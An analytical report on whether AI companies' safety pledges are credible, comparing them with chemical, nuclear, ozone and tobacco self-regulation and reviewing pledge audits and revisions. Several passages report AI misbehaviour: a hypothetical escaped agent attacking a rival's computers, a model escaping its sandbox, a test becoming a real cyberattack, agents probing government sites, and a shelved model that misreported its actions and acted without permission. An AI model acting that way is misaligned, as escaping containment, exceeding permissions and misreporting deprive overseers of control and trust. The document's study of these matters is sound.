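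Even hostile states have reason to report a serious accident, so use of the channel would not by itself show that trust is growing. Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a Norvian laboratory and starts attacking a rival's computers. If Norvia admits this, it loses 3 units through embarrassment and exposed secrets. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the rival will mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, in which case Norvia loses 30. The expected loss from silence is 6, so Norvia should send the warning even if it wishes the rival harm. With a smaller accident and a 5% chance of confusion, the expected loss from silence would be only 1.5, and a purely self-interested Norvia would say nothing. Reports of minor accidents and near misses would therefore be better evidence of growing trust than an alert in an emergency.

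| What to watch | Would favour competition for influence | Would favour small steps towards trust |
|---|---|---|
| The incident channel | It remains without a definition of an incident or named staff. | Both sides agree on a threshold and test the line regularly. |
| The alerts | Each side mostly complains about the other's models. | Each side reports accidents with its own models, including minor ones. |
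| Joint statements | Each government announces promises that the other does not repeat. | Both publish the same text, and later versions are more precise. |
| A crisis over Taiwan or trade | One side suspends the AI talks, as China suspended arms control talks in 2024. | The AI talks continue. |
| International bodies | Each government insists on its own forum. | Each accepts testing or reporting duties in a forum that the other leads. |
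| Weapons | Each side offers limits only on systems it does not want. | One side gives up a useful system in a way the other can check. |

So far, the evidence from joint statements and international bodies points to competition. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is evidence against this, but when he announced it he only expected the exchange to happen. The channel has not been publicly tested in a crisis. Even if it works well, the alerts may remain secret, which would leave outsiders with only the least informative rows of the table. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Agreeing there on a shared definition of an incident would be an easy way to show that the September agreement was more than an announcement.

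## Voluntary programmes and safety rules in other industries

Most AI pledges are too recent for anyone to measure their effects. Chemical companies, factory owners and governments have made comparable promises for decades, and some left detailed records of how they behaved before and after. Researchers have used these records to find out who joins voluntary programmes and whether members then behave differently.

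### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Suppose half the taxi firms in a city are careful and have 2 crashes a year each, and the other half are careless and have 6. If only the careful firms sign a safety pledge, signatories will have a third as many crashes as other firms, even if the pledge changes nothing. Suppose instead that only the careless firms sign, to reassure customers, and that the pledge cuts their crashes from 6 to 4. Signatories will still have twice as many crashes as other firms, so the pledge will look harmful even though it reduced crashes.

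Statisticians call this problem selection bias. Researchers can reduce it by comparing each member with its own earlier record or with similar non-members, but they can't fully adjust for unmeasured differences, such as how much a firm's managers care about safety.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that associations have imposed such codes only in industries that people distrust or think unsafe.

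The American chemical industry's main trade association launched such a code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it compulsory for members. It contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A company could in principle meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and for at least the first eight years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

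King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American law required these facilities to report their toxic emissions, so they could weight 246 chemicals by toxicity and compare each plant with others of its size and type. Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more than similar firms.

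Members also improved no faster than non-members. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. In one analysis members improved significantly more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme did not help its members improve than that it made them worse. But Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If non-members improved for that reason, comparing the two groups would hide a real benefit.

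Heavy polluters had a strategic reason to join, since membership made them look like everyone else and offered some protection after an accident. But they also had the most to learn from cleaner companies, so their membership is only weak evidence that they were cynical.

### Factories that paid for an audit

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found better results for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, plan how to correct problems and make particular people responsible. Certification costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, usually including an outside audit, and auditors return every year.

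Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air laws, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. Certified facilities were in breach of the rules 11.4% of the time in 2000 and 2001, compared with 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for which facilities chose to join, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification prevented about 25 days of non-compliance a year.

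Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. The adjustment is correct if the facilities that joined would otherwise have done worse than the rest, like the careless taxi firms. The main model assumes that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. This is debatable, since a plant that pollutes more may also find the rules harder to follow. However, certified facilities also did better under several other statistical methods, and *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) found that they polluted less on average too.

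### Audits, penalties and a regulator

Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 worked when Responsible Care did not, though they have no direct evidence for this. King and Lenox make a similar comparison with the American nuclear industry, which set up its own safety institute after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

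| Programme | Who checked members | What could happen to a laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members checked themselves | Expulsion, which the association did not use | No faster improvement than non-members |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors | It could fail its yearly audit, and government inspectors could still penalise it | Less time in breach of clean air rules |
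| The nuclear institute | The institute, with a government regulator behind it | The institute could report it to the regulator, which once ordered a shutdown | Lower accident risk, according to Rees |

Three programmes are too few to show which feature mattered most. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a company can comply with the law without cutting its emissions. But King similarly concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check members.

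Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to look for their own violations, report them and fix them. These facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with poor records were also less likely to follow through.

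These findings are compatible, because regular inspection makes it harder to neglect a promise, whereas a company that pledges under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. An observer should therefore put less trust in a pledge made just as a regulator is about to act, unless someone will check on it later. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

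Responsible Care eventually adopted some outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's response to critics that it had replaced the old codes and begun a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The results from the 1990s are therefore a poor guide to the later programme.

### Treaties that sort states without changing them

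Political scientists face the same difficulty when they study treaties. States generally comply with the treaties they sign, but they may sign only those that require little change. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) tested this with Article VIII, a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for things such as imports.

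The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for non-signatories. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before signing. Once von Stein adjusted for unmeasured differences between the two groups, the legal promise seemed to have little effect of its own.

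Governments may have removed the restrictions because they wanted to sign, in which case the treaty did influence them. Von Stein doubts this, partly because restrictions became somewhat more common again after the year of signing. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select willing states and hold them to their promise. They criticised the assumptions behind von Stein's method and, with a different method, still found that the commitment affected behaviour. Their theoretical point is sound, and the dispute is a reason not to rely on any single correction for selection bias.

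A treaty that only screens its members, without changing their behaviour, can still be useful to outsiders. Because the IMF discouraged unready governments from signing, investors could infer something about a country's policies from its signature. Human rights treaties have no such screening. In *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer found that governments with very bad records ratify them at similar rates to those with good ones. They interpret ratification by repressive governments as an easy way to gain legitimacy. In signalling models this is a pooling outcome, meaning that outsiders can't use ratification to distinguish good governments from bad ones.

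Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined whether 153 states became less repressive after ratifying UN human rights treaties, using data from 1976 to 1999. They rated each state's repression every year on a five-point scale, based on reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. States that had ratified more of the six main treaties were no less repressive, and in most of the analyses they were somewhat more so. By 1994 Iraq had ratified five of the six, and Amnesty was reporting extreme and systematic repression there.

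States repressed their citizens less when those citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that activists can use even an empty promise to embarrass the government that made it. This is plausible, but the causation could also be reversed, because people can join such organisations more easily under less repressive governments. The apparent harm from ratification is also uncertain. It weakened when the analysis allowed for changes over time, and the political scientist Christopher Fariss later argued that monitors had become stricter, which would hide real improvements.

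### DuPont and the ozone layer

Statistical studies rarely reveal why a particular company supported a rule. Two well-documented cases come closer, although each permits more than one explanation.

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. The following year DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. DuPont itself would judge whether the evidence met this condition. It opposed regulation for the next decade, but in 1986 it announced its support for international limits. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production.

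DuPont had a commercial reason to change its mind. CFCs were cheap, mature products that earned little and made up about 2% of its revenue. Substitutes would sell for several times as much, and few companies had the laboratories to develop them. A ban would make customers buy substitutes they would never otherwise have chosen. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so new limits would also hurt European producers, which still supplied CFCs for spray cans. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that some Europeans suspected American companies of having secretly developed substitutes.

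The evidence that DuPont had a secret lead in substitutes is weak. It had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and had none ready for large-scale sale in 1986. Its British competitor ICI began producing the main replacement for car air conditioners at about the same time as DuPont. A simpler explanation is that DuPont wanted an international agreement because it feared stricter American rules that would not apply to its foreign competitors.

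The timing of the final decision also favours a less cynical explanation. Early in 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise, and on 4 March its chairman replied that the science did not yet justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated areas. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The scientific evidence had changed in those three weeks, while the commercial case for substitutes had hardly moved. Still, the report made stricter rules more likely, which made an investment in substitutes safer, so DuPont could have reached the same decision for commercial reasons.

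The public benefited greatly from the CFC phase-out, whatever the motive behind it. According to a UN-backed assessment published in 2023, the ozone layer should recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out slowed global warming. Some of their substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases too, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down.

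### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed power over tobacco in 1996, and Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, was one of the companies that fought the claim in court. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2000. By then Philip Morris had begun to support regulation by Congress, and it later negotiated over a bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group. Philip Morris's smaller rivals opposed the bill and nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

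Their complaint had some basis. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and advertising limits make it harder for other brands to win customers from the leader. The law also required FDA approval for new products that differed significantly from those on sale in early 2007, while existing cigarettes could stay on the market. This resembles raising rivals' costs, since a large company can more easily afford the applications.

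Philip Morris's internal papers, made public through lawsuits, suggest another motive. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied them in 2005 and found that the company hoped regulation would restore its legitimacy and improve its position in court. Its bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. Publicly, the company said it wanted consistent rules and a way to bring less harmful products to market. Outsiders seldom see evidence of a company's motives as direct as these papers, which point to concern about reputation at least as much as concern about competitors.

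The law also burdened Philip Morris. The FDA charges tobacco companies fees according to their market share, so Philip Morris, as the market leader, pays the most. The agency can also order companies to reduce nicotine, though not to zero, and Philip Morris would lose the most if fewer people smoked. If the company expected the law to greatly increase its share of the cigarette market, it was largely disappointed, since Marlboro's share rose only from about 42% to about 44% in the next five years.

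The law probably helped public health somewhat, but its effect is harder to judge than in DuPont's case, and nobody can say how large it was. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, but it had already been falling for decades. The federal cigarette tax also more than doubled in 2009, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes. The law banned most flavoured cigarettes but left the FDA to decide later on menthol, the most popular flavour. Lawsuits by other tobacco companies delayed its graphic warning labels for more than a decade. Most large health charities supported the law, but some health researchers opposed it because they thought it would protect Philip Morris and make cigarettes look officially approved.

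### What carries over to AI developers

These statistical studies would be very difficult to repeat for frontier AI. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, most of them outside the programme. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and most have signed at least one safety pledge, so researchers would have few non-signatories to compare them with. Researchers can instead score each company against its own promises, but a score doesn't show what the company would have done without those promises.

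AI developers also have no equivalent of the toxic emissions reports, which used the same units for every plant and began before Responsible Care did. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A developer often chooses which safety test results to publish and may change the tests from one model to the next. If its new model does better on a new test, outsiders can't tell whether the model is safer or the test is easier.

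Rapid changes in AI models also weaken audits. A chemical plant may use the same process for years, so a yearly visit reveals a good deal about it. A developer that releases a model every few months could pass an audit in January and be selling a different product by summer. Auditors could check things that change less often, such as who has authority to stop a release, but they would need to return much more often to check the models themselves.

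The nuclear institute is in some ways a closer parallel than Responsible Care. It had few members, it focused on rare disasters rather than daily pollution, and an accident at one company would have hurt all the others. But King and Lenox point out that government regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear operators, and the institute could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant. AI developers compete intensely, so a similar institute might find it much harder to persuade them to report one another.

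DuPont's example applies least well to AI. DuPont could give up CFCs because they were a small part of its business and it expected to sell the replacements. A company that earns most of its money from frontier models would risk far more by promising to stop selling them. That risk would make the promise better evidence of sincerity than DuPont's was, but it also means few companies are likely to make one.

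## AI company pledges in compliance audits and later revisions

Audits of AI companies' pledges rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. Between 2022 and 2026, several companies had to choose between caution and money, and their choices are better evidence of how seriously they took their commitments.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The eight White House commitments of 2023 cover a company's products, security and dealings with the public. Signatories promised to red-team their models, which means having testers try to make them misbehave, and to share information about dangers with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, report what models can and can't do, research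 risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Fifteen companies signed the White House's AI commitments in 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The seven that signed in July 2023 made promises only about future models more powerful than any then available. The eight that signed that September made promises covering models more powerful than their own best one. The White House set no penalties and asked nobody to monitor the companies.

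At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would test its most capable models and respond to dangerous ones. Each would choose its own thresholds for intolerable risk. If a company could not keep a model's risks below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is much stronger than any in the White House list, although a company can weaken it by setting the thresholds high.

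Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, and more than half of those companies had announced theirs in 2025.

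### How 16 companies scored

The most detailed audit of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Its four researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what companies had published by the end of 2024. For red-teaming, they asked whether a company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers and whether the tests covered every danger on the White House's list. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them. The team settled the rest by discussion and blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

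| Signed | Score of each company | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The study's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but their scores on the individual indicators add up to 47% and 40%, and only these totals fit the group averages.

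The researchers suspect that early signatories did better because their practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, this is the same selection bias that complicates studies of treaties and chemical companies. But signing early may matter less than it seems, because the six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on carrying out such commitments. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored below the September group's average, though Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024. The Forum's members are also among the richest developers and can afford to hire people to write safety reports.

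Scores varied just as much between commitments. Companies averaged 92% for labelling audio and images, 64% for public reporting, 55% for research on societal risks and 53% for sharing information. They averaged only 35% for both red-teaming and work on society's problems, and 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Security for model weights came last, at 17% in the abstract and 23% in the detailed results. The two averages differ because the researchers scored Palantir 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

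The highest of these averages is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they could not break the promise to label such models' output. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 companies received the point for reporting their models' capabilities, but companies also report capabilities to advertise their models, so this is weak evidence of sincerity.

A low score may mean only that a company published little. Just one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could fulfill the other seven without disclosing it. Every developer has a commercial reason to prevent theft of its models, and publishing security details could help thieves, so many of the companies that scored zero for weight security probably do more than they disclose. Some of them hardly develop models at all. A company can also get credit for doing one helpful thing while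 doing something harmful. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

### Later audits and the Chinese commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a paper from the nonprofit SaferAI, audited the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science explains only part of the shortfall. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause.

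SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. A bigger limitation is that the audit covers only what the frameworks promise. xAI got one of the highest scores for its promise to disclose risk assessments, but then released its Grok 4 model without the usual test report.

The most recent independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers safety practices in general rather than any one pledge. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans to prevent a catastrophe humanity might not survive. The institute campaigns for stricter limits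 on AI, so the companies may doubt its neutrality.

Mistral came last even though it had signed the Seoul commitments, and the institute was still urging it to publish a full safety framework. Anyone who used the list of signatories to find careful companies would have misjudged Mistral.

In China, 17 companies signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, signatories such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A new version in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

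There is little evidence of compliance. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, though it credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about how often its models misbehave. A government-affiliated institute examined 15 Chinese models that write computer code and rated two as high risk. The ratings do not show whether the developers had run the tests they promised.

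Part of the Chinese pledge also repeated existing law, which since 2023 has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI that could influence public opinion. These assessments mainly cover content, so the promises to keep testing released models and to look for dangerous abuse add more to companies' existing duties. Those promises are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

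Auditors with access to private records could answer some of these questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Three promises that companies rewrote

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each rewritten a prominent promise.

| Company | Earlier promise | Revised promise |
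|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | To release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower (2023) | To safeguard highly capable models, but perhaps less strictly if a rival releases a comparable one without such safeguards |
| Google, 2025 | Not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms (2018) | To use human oversight and due diligence to keep its AI in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |
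| Anthropic, 2026 | To pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models (2023) | To delay only under certain conditions, such as having a clear lead over competitors |

An exception lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards prevent less harm once someone else has released a dangerous system, which makes sense if a criminal could switch to the rival's model. The exception would also save OpenAI money and help it keep customers.

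Stelling and colleagues object that clauses measuring risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together. If every developer had such a clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all the others to slightly above its own. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticized the company for omitting from its list of changes that it no longer required safety tests of most fine-tuned models (versions with extra training for particular tasks).

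Google's executives defended the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies which share democratic values should support national security. Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. The old pledge may have cost Google revenue. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

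In July 2025, five months after Google dropped the pledge, the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also relaxed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Competition for defence work is a more likely explanation for Google's decision than anything specific to Google, since several companies moved in the same direction.

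Anthropic described its original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. It published version 3 of the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that a developer who stopped alone might make the world less safe. It also said that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results and that the strictest security in the old policy would probably require help from governments. The new version added regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals. The revision benefits Anthropic commercially because the company is now much less likely to have to hold back its best models while OpenAI and Google go on selling theirs.

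Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this "moving goalposts", and the institute urged Anthropic to restore its old commitment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The new wording doesn't quite support that charge, since a company may reserve the right to release a dangerous model without ever doing so. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more modestly that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

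### Restraint that cost something

Anthropic says it finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude did not go on sale until March 2023. Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot.

Anthropic's delay is still fairly weak evidence. The company had made no public promise to wait, and outsiders know its reasons only from its own later account, which helps its reputation for caution. As a small start-up, it might also have struggled to serve millions of users. A long delay was not unusual either, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

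Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more informative because the company knew the possible consequences of refusing. Its terms barred the armed forces from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally gives suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic refused. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Pentagon officials denied this and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out.

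The government then applied the label, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors to end even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Anthropic's executives told a court that these measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", though the Pentagon could still choose another supplier (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label in a separate case, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

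The refusal also had commercial benefits. Within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and a reputation for principle probably helps Anthropic recruit researchers. But Anthropic could not have counted on these benefits to make up for the lost business, some of which was likely to go to competitors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

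Anthropic's limits are narrower than the publicity might suggest. After reports linked Claude to a missile strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran, Amodei said he did not know how the armed forces had used Claude. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

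Anthropic defied the Pentagon the same week it published a weaker version of its scaling policy, so either decision alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the other.

OpenAI slowed its AI training in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. 刘 (2026), a Chinese business journalist, reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that one of OpenAI's safety tests had turned into a real cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 刘, OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

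OpenAI also said that Astra, one of its next models, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. This possibility triggered stricter internal security, so the framework seems to have influenced what the company did. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports a second pause within three months.

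The August pause came when OpenAI was under pressure to grow. Its revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Slowing down could be expensive, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the pause would affect only more distant releases. Some online commenters suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't rule out either explanation, because they can't tell a failing run from a dangerous one.

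Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch the model by October, according to Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal story, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and carried on with tasks without asking permission.

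A model that deceives its users is a bad product, and releasing it might have led to lawsuits or stricter laws. OpenAI therefore had business reasons to withhold it, even though announcing the deception would be a strange way to market a new product. OpenAI also expected its future models to be even more capable, so it was giving up only a single release.

### The five tests applied

The table applies the five tests for a pledge to six of these cases.

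| Case | What it pays, and when | Dearer if insincere? | Visible breach? | Can change it alone? | Costs rivals more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 weapons pledge | Defence work, while the pledge lasts | Probably | Partly, as some contracts are secret | Yes, and it did | No |
| Anthropic's 2023 pause pledge | Nothing until safeguards fall behind | Yes, if it keeps the pledge | Mainly for released models | Yes, and it did | No |
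| OpenAI's 2025 clause | Nothing, and it may save money | No | Only if OpenAI announces the change | Yes | No |
| The delay of Claude | Sales in 2022 and 2023 | Probably | There was no public promise to break | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's military limits | Government business from 2026 | Yes | Rarely, as military uses are often secret | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's pause and shelved model | Training time and delayed sales | Yes, unless the models were failing anyway | For releases, but not for training | Yes | No |

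Of the six commitments, Anthropic's military limits do best, mainly because the company kept to them after the Pentagon had threatened to penalize it for doing so. None of the six would directly burden rivals more than the company that made it, and several helped rivals. The suspicion that companies use safety to burden competitors therefore fits requests for binding rules better than it fits these cases. A company can still gain legitimacy from restraint, or use it to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary.

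The answers to the fourth test may be starting to change. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In mid-2026, OpenAI took in that much revenue about every 20 minutes. The law also gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate, and companies can still revise their frameworks.

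### Why revising a promise does not prove that it was insincere

In 2023 Anthropic could reasonably have hoped that competitors would copy its pause pledge or that governments would require one. By 2026 neither had happened as much as a sincere company might have wanted. Anthropic could therefore have changed its mind in good faith, but an insincere company would have faced the same competition and offered the same explanation.

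Suppose that half of the companies that make a pledge are sincere, and that after three years of growing competition, 60% of the sincere companies and 90% of the insincere ones weaken their pledges. A company that weakened its pledge then has a 40% chance of having been sincere at the start, down from 50%, while one that kept its pledge has an 80% chance. On these assumptions, observers learn much more when a company keeps its pledge despite competition than when it revises it.

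The timing of a revision can be more revealing than its content. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework that August no longer included them. xAI appears to have removed the limits because its model had crossed them, though it could reply that the draft was not yet a commitment.

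Anthropic's conduct in May 2025 is harder to interpret. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered some attacks by Anthropic's own staff. But it then applied the remaining protections, including filters to block help with biological weapons, before establishing that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

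Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening when companies don't publish and justify each change. A full record would show whether a company tightens some rules as it loosens others, as one would expect if it were learning from experience. If every change relaxed a limit shortly before the company's next model reached it, insincerity would be a much better explanation. Even then, the company might have meant its first promise and later given in to pressure, and only its internal records from the time could show whether it had.

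## Lobbying records and the charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had written that AI was more like something grown than something made.

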